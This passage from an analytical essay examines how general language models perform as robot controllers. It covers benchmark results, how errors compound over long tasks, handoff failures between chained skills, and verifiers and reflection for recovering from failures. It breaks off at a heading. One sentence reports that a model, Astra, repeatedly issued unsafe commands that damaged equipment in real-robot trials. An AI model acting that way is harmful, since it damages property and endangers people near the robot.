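Both benchmarks compare general models only with one another, while RoboColiseum, a set of 78 simulated tasks, also includes trained policies. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reports that general models beat the trained policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four general models did worse than a trained policy called Paimon at general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring. Results on RoboDojo were split in much the same way.

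The article also describes a failure that had little to do with motor skill. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the prompt mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Plugging in a phone was harder, because Astra could pick up the phone but couldn't line up the charging port. A longer prompt might also fix the grip problem in other kitchens, but the charging problem seems more likely to need a trained policy or a better sensor.

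### Newer models and real robots

The models in most of these tests are already a generation old. On November 25, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The release followed an October test with physical robot arms. Each model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026).

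GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at the toy piano, the abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Fitting the part requires some precision, so the first Astra's 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks may not be a good predictor of how newer models perform.

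The models did badly at ordinary housework. In 90 attempts across all models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Trained policies can fold laundry, as π0.7 and Helix 2.5 have shown, but loading the machine is a different task, and Artificial Analysis reports no result for a trained policy on it.

In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Fable 5.2 second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. The index works like a chess rating, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Because it measures relative performance, a model can lead the index and still fail most of the time. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model finishes 10% of the hardest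 tasks, and each success takes roughly half an hour and costs $115 in model use.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict. Playground believes this is because AI companies have begun to fine-tune their general models for robot use, though it acknowledges that the public results can't confirm this. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra may need no trained policy beneath it because it has already had some robot training itself, and supporters of trained policies could fairly say that robot experience was necessary after all.

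Other evidence from real robots is sparse. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra instead chose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier version. This suggests that designs relying on fixed skills may perform poorly, though Toloka did not test a trained policy. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own real-robot trials because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

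Keeping a trained policy also has a practical benefit that success rates don't measure. Williams points out that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

### What a fair test would need

*RobotWorld* and the Arena's planning and manipulation tests allow a single attempt per task, so they can't distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that succeeds half the time and was lucky. *RobotWorld* also used records of Astra's runs to set several of its limits on attempts, which may have suited Astra better than its rivals.

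Simulators also usually pause while the model generates its response. In one of the Galbot Team's walking tests, Astra needed 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each to produce 30 seconds of movement. The calls took nearly three hours in total, and a real humanoid would have needed another way to keep its balance during the waits.

A fair test would run a general model alone, the same model with a policy, and the policy alone, all on the same real robot and from the same starting states. All three would get the same camera views and, where they can use them, the same written instructions. Both setups with the general model would also share the same rules for memory and for looking again. Half the tasks should come from the policy's training and half should be new to it, because whether the policy helps seems to depend on whether it was trained on the task. The clock should keep running while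 the model thinks, and the cost of each attempt should be recorded. Simulation can already provide part of this. Embodied First Exam, a benchmark from Hu and colleagues, has a mode in which the simulated world keeps moving, at reduced speed, while the model deliberates.

The test would also have to be large. If the five-point overall difference in the RoboCasa365 results is real, and the two systems' outcomes differ about as often as they did there, researchers would need around 800 matched starts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is over ten times as many as the Galbot Team used. A 20-point difference, like the one on unfamiliar tasks, might take only about 80.

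None of the comparisons so far isolates the third design, in which something outside the model checks every plan. To test it, researchers would need to run each of the three systems again with the check in place, and count collisions and breakages as well as finished tasks. If the combination of general model and trained policy also did best on tasks new to the policy, that would be strong evidence that general models still need trained control beneath them. If it did best only on familiar tasks, it would make more sense to treat the policy as one more tool that the general model calls for chores the policy was trained on.

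## How errors build up over long tasks

Robots do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. In the RoboCasa365 comparison, for example, π0.5 alone did far worse at multi-step tasks than at single skills, although it had trained on both. The simplest explanation is that every step sometimes fails, and a long task has more steps. If so, engineers should concentrate on making each skill more reliable. But chaining skills may also create failures that don't occur when a skill runs alone, because each skill has to start from whatever state the previous one left. Improving single skills would then help less with whole tasks than engineers might hope.

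Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success regardless of how the earlier steps went. The chance that all 20 succeed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. To finish nine tasks in ten, the robot would need each step to succeed 99.5% of the time.

Retries help a great deal. Let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds, $d$ the share of failures that the robot notices, and $r$ the share that it can undo. If the robot may retry each step once, its chance of finishing all $n$ steps is

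$$\big(p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,p\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 95%, $d$ at 80% and every failure reversible, the robot finishes the 20-step task about 79% of the time. Without retries, each step would have to succeed 98.8% of the time to match that. If the robot can't undo half of its failures, for example because the cup has broken or rolled under the fridge, it finishes about 53% of the time.

All of this assumes independence. The exact rule for a chain of steps without retries is

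$$P(\text{task}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{step } k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,k-1 \text{ succeeded})$$

Engineers usually measure a skill's success rate from a tidy starting position, and that rate may differ from the conditional rate in the formula. The difference can favour the robot. If every step always works in half of all kitchens and works 90% of the time in the other half, the average success rate per step is 95%, but the robot finishes 56% of its 20-step tasks, not the 36% predicted by multiplying the average rates. A robot that does worse than that prediction must be losing more at the transitions between steps than it gains from variation between kitchens.

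### Drifting away from the demonstrations

Errors can also build up within a single skill. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. Their training covers only the situations the expert encountered, so one mistake may put a policy in a situation it wasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another.

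Suppose the policy picks a wrong command with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations. Over $T$ commands, its chance of making at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case that mistake spoils the whole run, at a cost of up to $T$ wrong commands, so the expected number of mistakes can reach

$$T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound. A robot that takes 50 commands a second carries out 1,000 in a 20-second grasp. If it made independent mistakes on one command in 10,000, it would average 0.1 mistakes per grasp, while the bound allows 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach the bound. A particular robot may still do far better.

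Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data from the policy's own mistakes. The policy first trains on demonstrations and then runs by itself. For each situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The researchers add these examples to the old ones, retrain on everything, and repeat. The extra cost compared with the expert is then roughly

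$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. But if a wrong action breaks the cup, even an expert can't rescue the rest of the task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound again grows with the square of $T$. DAgger therefore depends on mistakes being reversible, just as the retries do. It also needs an expert to say what to do in many awkward situations, which is easier in the video games Ross and colleagues tested it on than with a robot arm.

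These results suit actions that are either right or wrong, such as a move on a chess board. A robot's hand position never exactly matches the expert's, so by that standard the robot is wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy's error when it runs can be larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out quickly by themselves.

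The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any policy that imitates well enough therefore destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then grow. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands started out worse than ordinary imitation, but its errors did not accumulate.

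The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some fixed random noise. It doesn't apply to action chunks, because within a chunk the robot follows commands chosen earlier. It also need not apply to diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise much as flow matching does. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation, and better still with chunks of four or eight actions. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent exponential error growth. Since VLAs like π0.7 use both chunks and flow matching, the exponential result probably doesn't describe them. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

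### The same skills from clean and messy starts

The theory describes one policy drifting away from its training data. A robot can also end up outside its training data at a handoff from one skill to the next, even when no error has occurred. For example, a driving skill may stop in full view of a can, as requested, but too far away for the arm to reach it. An opened door may hide the next object from the camera.

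Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, a study from July, measured how much this matters. They trained versions of π0.5 on skills from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities, and tested the same trained skills under two conditions. In the first, the simulator restored the exact scene from which a human demonstrator had begun that skill. The skills did well:

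| Skill | Successes from a clean start |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 28 of 29 |
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |

In the second condition, an agent chained the skills into ten household tasks, so each skill started from the state the previous one had left. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the head and wrist cameras every 200 simulator steps. The agent moved on to the next skill only if the check passed. Otherwise, it could continue the current skill, retry it or replan. The agent ran each task three times, each time from a different starting arrangement.

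On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan. It completed half the plan for turning on a radio and 46% of the plan for making popcorn, but none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs. In the round that Rui and colleagues analysed in detail, it finished only one of the ten tasks, turning on the radio.

Steps that began from a clean start succeeded 87% of the time overall. If every step succeeded that often wherever it started, a robot without retries would complete about 45% of the average plan before its first failure. The real system completed less than half of that, even with retries. The number of finished tasks is less informative, because the same assumption predicts about two in ten, which is hard to distinguish from the one in ten observed. In the detailed round, 100 of 232 skill attempts (43%) succeeded, but this somewhat exaggerates the drop from 87% because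 a step the robot keeps retrying counts several times.

The researchers used the verifier's stated reasons to classify 130 failed attempts:

- Control caused 58. In 31 of these the hand reached the object but didn't get or keep hold of it, in 15 it reached a handle, switch or button without working it, and in 12 it put the object in the wrong position.
- Finding the target caused 37. After driving somewhere or opening a door, the robot had lost sight of the object or picked out the wrong one.
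- Readiness for the next skill caused 35. The robot drove towards the object and stopped out of arm's reach.

The second and third groups are the clearest handoff failures, and together they outnumber the first. The control failures are harder to interpret. They could be ordinary misses, but picking up had worked 28 of 29 times from clean starts, so many of them were probably related to where the robot was standing or how the object was lying.

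A separate test changed only the definition of arriving. When the check accepted any position in the right area, the system finished none of the ten tasks. When the check required the object to be within arm's reach, the system finished the radio task, and driving attempts rose from 74 to 99. Failed attempts also rose, from 115 to 130, partly because the stricter check rejected positions that the old one had accepted. Even with the stricter check, the robot often couldn't reach a good position from where it was, however many times it tried.

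Rui and colleagues suggest that each check should test whether the robot is ready for the next step. Before a grasp, the object should be visible and within the gripper's reach. Before placing something in a container, the robot should be holding it and the container's opening should be accessible. This amounts to testing whether the current state is in the next option's initiation set before leaving the current option. They haven't tried the full version. They also suspect that more clean demonstrations wouldn't close the gap, since the skills already do well from clean starts. They think the training data should instead include the messy states that real chains of skills produce. DAgger applies the same idea within a single skill.

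The evidence has several weak points. Some skills had only six or seven clean-start trials, one person scored progress through each plan, and valid alternative plans earned no credit. The two conditions also used different tests of success. The vision-language model judged isolated skills and people reviewed its decisions, while the simulator checked whole tasks against the benchmark's formal goal.

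### Testing the independence assumption

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared a chained system's success rate with the rate predicted by the product rule. The system attempted 20 RoboCasa365 tasks, each with two to 15 subtasks, that required the robot to drive between work areas. Kimi K3, a general model, chose the subtasks, and a single VLA did both the driving and the handling. The VLA succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks. If every subtask succeeded independently at that rate, the system would finish 41% of the tasks, but it finished 19%. That is the result expected if each subtask succeeded about 64% of the time.

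That gap can't all be attributed to handoffs, because the single-skill tests used different tasks from the long ones and may have been easier. The results by task length give some reason to suspect that they were. Tasks with two to four subtasks succeeded 23% of the time against a prediction of 50%, and longer tasks 11% against 25%. If every handoff added extra risk of failure, the longer tasks should have fallen further short of the prediction, but both groups succeeded at a little under half the predicted rate. However, the longer tasks had only four successes in 35 attempts, so this pattern could easily be chance.

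The researchers then attributed each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. An uncorrected empty grasp therefore counted as a grasping failure, even if the robot later made the placing motion without the object. By this rule, 21.0% of the failures came from planning, 25.9% from driving and positioning the base, and 53.1% from handling objects. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled cases.

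Next they tried to fix these problems without retraining the VLA, adding one component at a time and testing each addition on the same 100 episodes. Short guides made from demonstration videos raised success from 19% to 25%, and adding a visual memory raised it to 29%. Positioning the base better raised it to 40%, and slightly correcting the hand's position raised it to 47%. On new scenes, the complete system finished 49% of tasks, compared with 18% for the original. On a real two-armed robot with wheels, the complete system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with five for the original.

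The base positioning is the best evidence here that handoffs matter. Before the robot handles an object, software measures the distance to it with a depth camera. Anything within 75 cm counts as reachable. Between 75 cm and a metre, the base shifts by up to 25 cm, and beyond a metre the system plans a new place to stand. Removing only the distance check lowered the complete system's success rate from 47% to 36%. The VLA was the same in both cases, so the higher success rate came from starting it in better positions.

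Fixing the early problems exposed later ones. Planning failures fell from 17 to one and positioning failures from 21 to five, but handling failures rose from 43 to 47. Twelve of those 47 came from episodes that had failed at planning or positioning and now got far enough to fail at handling. A breakdown of failures therefore describes one version of a system, and the largest category may change when engineers fix something.

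A better policy can also make up much of the difference. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a VLA running without an agent above it, finished 44% of the original scenes and 45% of the new ones, almost as many as the complete system. Its training differed from the other VLA's in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether its individual movements were more reliable or it handled awkward starts better.

### What a planner above the policy changes

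A planner can improve performance on long tasks without making the policy any better at short ones. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (June 2026), Hu, Shridhar and colleagues ran the same Google DeepMind VLA in three ways on simulated tabletop tasks with a two-armed robot. The VLA received either the whole instruction, short commands from a simple planner, or short commands from the best planner the researchers could put together. Each simulated figure is a success rate over 1,000 trials.

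| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions | Fruits placed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner raised the success rate on long tasks by 15 percentage points but made no difference on short ones, so success on long tasks depended on more than reliability on short ones. A VLA trains mostly on short recordings, so a short command resembles its training more closely than a long instruction does. The planner could also repeat a command that hadn't worked.

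The improvement from the simple planner to the best one is harder to interpret, because four things changed at once. The best planner reasoned before answering, received a written description of which objects were touching, used a summary of earlier attempts at the same task, and continued each command until a success detector detected that it had worked. In simulation, the description and the detector both used simulator data that a real robot wouldn't have. The best planner also did better on short tasks. As a rough check, suppose the simple planner's 40.6% success rate on long tasks came from independent steps that each succeeded 69.6% of the time. Raising that rate to 78.2% would lift long-task success to about 54%, which accounts for only half of the improvement.

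The real robot had to put fruit on plates of matching colours without the simulator's information, but it ran only five trials. The whole study also used scenes that didn't change by themselves and assumed that latency didn't matter. A planner that stops to reason before every command would have a harder time in a busy kitchen.

In the single-factor tests, the rule for returning control to the planner mattered on long tasks but hardly at all on short ones. A small VLA given extra training on demonstrations from the test simulator did worst of the three VLAs, especially on long tasks. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues think it had become worse at following instructions worded slightly differently. In a similar test, π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time under a planner but only 32% after extra training on a single instruction. Extra training on one movement can therefore make a policy less useful in a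 chain, where it has to respond to whatever command the planner sends.

### Long plans without feedback

Plans can also fail because they are long, even if the robot has no trouble grasping and moving objects. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. Most of it covers software agents, but one part has two simulated robot arms and three coloured cubes. The model receives the cubes' positions and writes a complete plan from four actions: go home, move a hand to a position, grasp and release. The simulator then carries out the plan, and the model cannot revise it.

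GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks, but its success rate fell to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. If a task consisted of ten independent subtasks, each as reliable as the shortest task, GPT-5-mini would complete all ten 46% of the time and Claude 69%. Both models did worse than that on all the longer tasks, so something about the longer plans made each part less reliable.

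Both models date from 2025. Each of these rates is a multiple of 1/27, so each probably comes from only 27 attempts. The test also leaves out most of what an agent loop is for, since the model never sees the result of a step. The collapse is good evidence against writing a long plan once and trusting it, but it doesn't show that a model that checks the scene after each step would fail the same way.

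Wang, Bai and colleagues used failed runs and earlier research to sort failures into seven categories, three of which they describe as rare in short tasks. In these three, the model ignores an instruction that is still in its context, loses information because the history no longer fits, or keeps building on an earlier mistake. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on language-model agents and likewise concludes that failures grow faster than task length, and that success on subtasks doesn't reliably carry over to whole tasks. The review mainly covers software agents rather than robots.

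### From a misplaced cup to a false memory

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in an open cabinet, but a reflection makes its depth camera place the cup 4 cm too far back. The planner calls the grasp skill, and the hand knocks the cup behind the kettle on its way to the wrong spot. The fingers then close on nothing, but the skill ends normally because it stops once they have closed.

The verifier now checks a new image. The gripper hides anything it might be holding, and the cup is no longer on the counter, so the image looks as it would after a successful grasp. The verifier reports success, and the memory records that the cup is in the gripper.

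The placing skill therefore starts with an empty hand, which its demonstrations never included. It moves the arm into the cabinet, opens the fingers and withdraws. The second check also passes because a similar cup was already on the shelf, so the robot records the task as done in its memory and closes the cabinet door. If someone asks for the cup an hour later, the robot will rely on that record and look in the cabinet.

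One position error has led the robot to record two successes, so it doesn't notice the failure or retry. In the retry formula, $d$ is an average over all failures, but it is zero for this one because the bump that ruined the grasp also removed the evidence of failure. The earlier belief calculation, in which one positive check made it 97% likely that the hand held the cup, has the same weakness because it assumes that the camera check usually detects failed grasps. If the check passes every time the cup disappears from the counter, a positive result can't distinguish this kind of failure from a successful grasp. The planner instructions in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* warn against one part of this mistake by stating that a closed gripper doesn't prove the robot is holding anything.

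An agent loop can stop the error at several points, for example by having the robot look behind the kettle or measure the force on its fingers.

### An experiment that would settle it

On present evidence, chaining skills creates failures beyond those of the individual skills. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the same skills made much less progress when chained than their clean-start results would predict. In RoboCasa365, moving the robot to a better starting place helped a great deal with no change to the policy. But unreliable steps are still a large part of the problem. Handling objects was the biggest single cause of failure in both studies, and it caused almost all the remaining failures after the fixes in RoboCasa365.

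Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same long tasks in a simulator with and without a reset before each skill. The reset would keep the progress so far but put the robot and the objects it needs in a clean starting position for the next skill. If the success rate without resets is close to the product of the skills' clean-start success rates, the robot only needs more reliable skills. If it is well below that product and resets close the gap, the handoffs between skills are causing the extra failures. If success stays low even with resets, the problem is in the planning, the memory or the checks. Rui and colleagues mention this kind of reset as future work, because their set-up couldn't restore the starting state of an arbitrary skill. The test would need the same definition of success in every condition. About 70 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a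 gap as large as the one between 41% and 19%.

Researchers could also test whether handoffs are the main problem by giving two copies of a skill different extra training. One copy would get demonstrations from clean starts, and the other would get the same number from states that earlier skills had left behind. If handoffs are the main problem, the second copy should do much better on whole tasks, even if the two score the same from clean starts. The reset experiment would also work on a real robot, with a person tidying up between skills. That would be slow, but it would avoid relying on a simulator for the details of contact, where many of these failures begin.

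## Whether a robot can notice and repair its own failures

A retry only helps if the robot detects the failure. The robot that knocked the cup behind the kettle never tried again, because both of its checks passed. To prevent this, many designs use reflection, in which a model assesses what happened and what to change. Supporters expect reflection to catch errors early, much as a programming agent reads an error message and fixes the code. Sceptics reply that the assessment often comes from the same model using the same cameras, so it may miss the error or act on a plausible but wrong explanation.

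Both sides may be right about different parts of the job, which has four steps:

- Detection: the robot notices that its hand is empty.
- Diagnosis: it works out that the depth camera placed the cup too far back.
- Choice of repair: it decides to look behind the kettle and grasp from another side.
- Confirmation: it checks that the cup is now in its hand.

A robot that detects an empty grasp can often recover by trying again, without diagnosing the cause. Diagnosis can't help if the robot never notices the failure. Most experiments report a single success rate for all four steps, so it is hard to tell which steps worked.

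### What a verifier has to go on

The easiest evidence for a robot to get is the skill's return code. If a motion planner finds no path, it returns an error, and the robot can normally trust that the arm didn't move. A "success" code is less informative, since it may mean only that the fingers have closed.

Force is better evidence for a grasp. Fingers that close on a cup stop early and push against it, while fingers that close on air keep going. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub, 2026) describes Watchdog, a monitor built on this principle for a wheeled robot with one arm. Watchdog waits for the gripper's signals to settle, uses a slight lift to rule out mere contact, and then labels the grasp as success, empty, slip, weak, stall or timeout. In controlled tests, it recognised 43 of 50 empty grasps and wrongly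 labelled 5 of 50 good grasps as empty. Force can't show which cup the robot is holding, so the system can also compare a camera image with the request.

Images show the widest range of conditions, including whether a door is open or a cup is upright, but a model still has to judge from them whether a task is finished. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small language model, Qwen3-14B, got this kind of judgment wrong on household tasks in a simulator that describes everything in text. When the model judged from its own history whether a step was complete, it moved on too early 16% of the time, and late or never 15% of the time.

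ProLoop first lists the conditions a step should bring about. A small trained classifier then compares each condition with the recorded state and marks it as supported, unresolved or contradicted. The robot moves on only when every condition is supported, and corrects itself if one is contradicted or an action was invalid. The "unresolved" label separates missing evidence from evidence of failure. For example, if a mug's temperature is unknown, the robot should keep heating the mug or measure its temperature rather than assume the step has failed.

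With these checks, the robot never moved on early and was late only 1.3% of the time. Completed tasks rose from 85% to 97%. When the language model judged the same list of conditions without the classifier, it completed 87%, so the list alone was not enough. ProLoop did not need visual perception in the text simulator. On a real two-armed robot, it completed 18 of 20 tasks, but Zou and colleagues ran no other system for comparison.

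### What each kind of error costs

When a robot wrongly judges that a step succeeded, it continues without fixing the mistake, as it did with the cup behind the kettle. It can also mistake a success for a failure and undo the step, for example by letting go of a cup it was holding.

Which error matters more depends partly on how good the skill already is. Suppose a skill succeeds with probability $p$. The verifier detects a share $d$ of its failures and wrongly reports a share $f$ of its successes as failures. The robot retries once after every reported failure. If letting go of the cup costs only time, checking changes the success rate by

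$$p(1-p)(d-f)$$

Checking then helps whenever $d$ is larger than $f$. With Watchdog's measured rates, a skill that works 80% of the time would improve to 92%.

If letting go breaks the cup, a false alarm ends the task, and the change becomes

$$p\big[(1-p)\,d - f\big]$$

The 80% skill still improves, to 86%, but a skill that works 95% of the time falls to 90%. This verifier helps only skills that work less than about 88% of the time. If a better grasping skill replaces a mediocre one, a verifier that used to help can therefore start to lower the success rate, because most of its alarms will now be false. The obvious remedy is to check again, with another camera or a slight lift, before the robot does anything it can't undo.

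Wang and colleagues report large improvements from their whole system. With a distracting object beside the target, it grasped the right object in all ten trials, while a single unchecked attempt never did. But the system also hides other objects from the grasping model, which seems to explain most of the difference. In a separate test with ten trials per version, successful grasps fell from ten to four when the system didn't hide objects, to seven without Watchdog, and to nine without the retry. The last drop is too small to show that retrying helped.

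### Catching an error before the skill ends

A robot that checks for errors only at the end of a skill may notice one too late to fix it. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks while the robot is still carrying out an action chunk. A separate world model learns to predict what the cameras should show a moment later, given the commands the robot is following. If the real images keep differing from its predictions, an alarm makes the VLA rewrite the rest of the chunk. In the paper's illustration, an object slips at command 15 of 50. The alarm comes at command 20 and the corrected movement starts at command 23, whereas without the monitor the VLA would see no new image until command 50.

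The monitor needs the robot's commands because the scene keeps changing as the robot works, and most of the changes are intended. Liu and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful runs. CheckVLA then detected 78% of deliberate disturbances in time for a repair, compared with 49% for a version that didn't use the commands.

On RoboCasa365, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of attempts, compared with 27.6% for a version that replanned at regular intervals with almost the same number of VLA calls. Better timing accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the 8.5-point gap. The rest came from a better way of rewriting the action chunk and from a memory of earlier progress. All of these tests were in simulation.

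Once a robot has detected an error, much still depends on the repair. The same study replayed identical alarms and varied only the response. Rewriting all the remaining commands rescued 13.2% of runs and spoiled 6.8%. Keeping part of the old movement, and more of it when the alarm was mild, rescued 16.9% and spoiled 2.8%. In runs without deliberate disturbances, almost half of the failures occurred when the policy was confident but the monitor reported high risk. About three quarters of these were still recoverable, yet the repair rescued only 31%.

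CheckVLA does not identify why a movement went wrong, so its results support detection and repair but do not test diagnosis. Its mathematical guarantee limits how often successful runs trigger a first false alarm, provided that conditions match those used for calibration, but does not limit how often failures are missed.

*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) describes a different test, in which a lightweight verifier computes an action from the newest image at each step and the large VLA replans if the planned action differs too much. This can catch an outdated plan. But if the verifier and the plan are both based on the same wrong position for the cup, their actions will match and the VLA won't replan.

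### Explaining what went wrong

Early work on diagnosis used written explanations. *REFLECT* (2023) summarized a robot's sensor history, had a language model explain the failure, and passed the explanation to a planner that corrected the plan. It was tested on failed runs, so the results can't show how often a system would report a failure in a successful run. *AHA* (2024) trained a vision-language model on simulated failures to detect and explain them. The model's explanations stayed close to the kinds of failure it had trained on. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) separately scored how well a system identified when a failure happened and how well it explained the failure.

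Asking a model narrow questions about a failure seems to work better than asking it to reflect in general. In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025), a language model first decides whether a failed step matters. A robot that fails to clean a mug because the mug is already clean, for example, should move on. If the step matters, the model looks for a missing precondition, such as an empty hand, and then for a workaround, such as using a different object. With GPT-4o, this method raised the share of tasks completed in simulated homes from 24.9% to 36.5%. When the same model had the same information but reasoned freely about the failure, it completed 30.9%.

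In that experiment, the simulator reported every failed action and supplied the true state of every object. It also determined whether the whole task had failed, and therefore whether the model got a final chance to reflect. So Farag and colleagues tested how well the model could diagnose and repair failures when detection was nearly perfect.

Reflective Test-Time Planning lets reflection change the model's weights while the robot is working. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, use three language models. The first proposes several actions, the second scores each from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The third assesses the result. At milestones, such as leaving a room, it also rescores earlier actions in hindsight. For example, putting a small object in a compartment may look like a success until the robot finds that the object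 has taken the only space for a larger one.

The system turns each hindsight score $s$ into a reward $r$ and adjusts the first model to reduce the loss $\ell$:

$$r = \frac{2s}{100} - 1, \qquad \ell = -\,r \log p(a \mid x)$$

Here $p(a \mid x)$ is the model's probability of choosing action $a$ given the prompt $x$, which contains the task and the current observation. A score of 80 gives a reward of 0.6, which makes the action more likely. A score of 20 gives −0.6, which makes it less likely. The second model also trains on the hindsight assessments, so that it learns to foresee such problems.

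Hong and colleagues report large gains on two benchmarks they designed, but only when the robot both scored actions beforehand and learned from them afterwards. The robot also receives a signal for whether each action succeeded, so it doesn't have to notice an empty grasp itself. A wrong diagnosis can do more lasting harm with this method because it changes the model's weights. The error can then affect later decisions until further training corrects it, whereas a mistaken note can be deleted when the task ends.

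### Keeping a repair for later tasks

A repair saved as a program is easier to inspect than one made by changing a model's weights. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes robot programs, runs them in simulation and reads a record of each call's inputs, outputs and return status, with images from just before and after the call.

In one task the robot found a radio on a table but couldn't reach it. The record showed that the camera had located the radio correctly, but the navigation calls kept returning planning errors. The agent worked out that the program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 cm of the table's edge, closer than the planner's collision rules allowed. It added a routine that tries other directions of approach and left the vision and grasping code unchanged. The robot then picked up the radio.

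The system saves such a repair only after a fresh agent reproduces the success on the original task. It stores the repair with a description of the failure and of when to apply the fix. Lu and colleagues also found that an agent can keep patching one bad strategy, so they have it write several different programs in each round and continue from the best.

With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% success on 80 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the positions and goals in familiar tasks. On long tasks it had not practised, it succeeded 31% of the time using a library of repairs from other tasks, compared with 4% for the earlier CaP-Agent0. A strong model can therefore debug robot programs when it has detailed records. But it does so during practice, where the simulator scores each attempt and can reset the scene. On LIBERO-PRO, the finished program then runs in new scenes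 without further rewriting. A robot that makes a mistake partway through a real task has no simulator to score the attempt or reset the scene.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system called RATs, which sets itself practice tasks before any user gives it one. Separate agents check the plan, the code, each step and the final goal, and another diagnoses failures. Working functions enter the library as "experimental". They become "verified" after repeated success, or "deprecated" and hidden after repeated failure.

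RATs averaged 43.8% success on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0. In a smaller test without any practised skills, RATs still reached 36.3% through planning, checking and retrying, so most of the gain did not depend on the skill library. When CaP-Agent0 used the library in a different simulator, its average success rose from 40.3% to 49.1%, but successful handovers between two arms fell from 12 to 10 in 50. That drop could be chance, though Zhang and colleagues warn that a badly matched skill can hurt performance. They also acknowledge that RATs relies heavily on vision-language models to verify results. If a verifier kept accepting the same bad grasp, the system would promote the skill that produced it.

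### A real poker table

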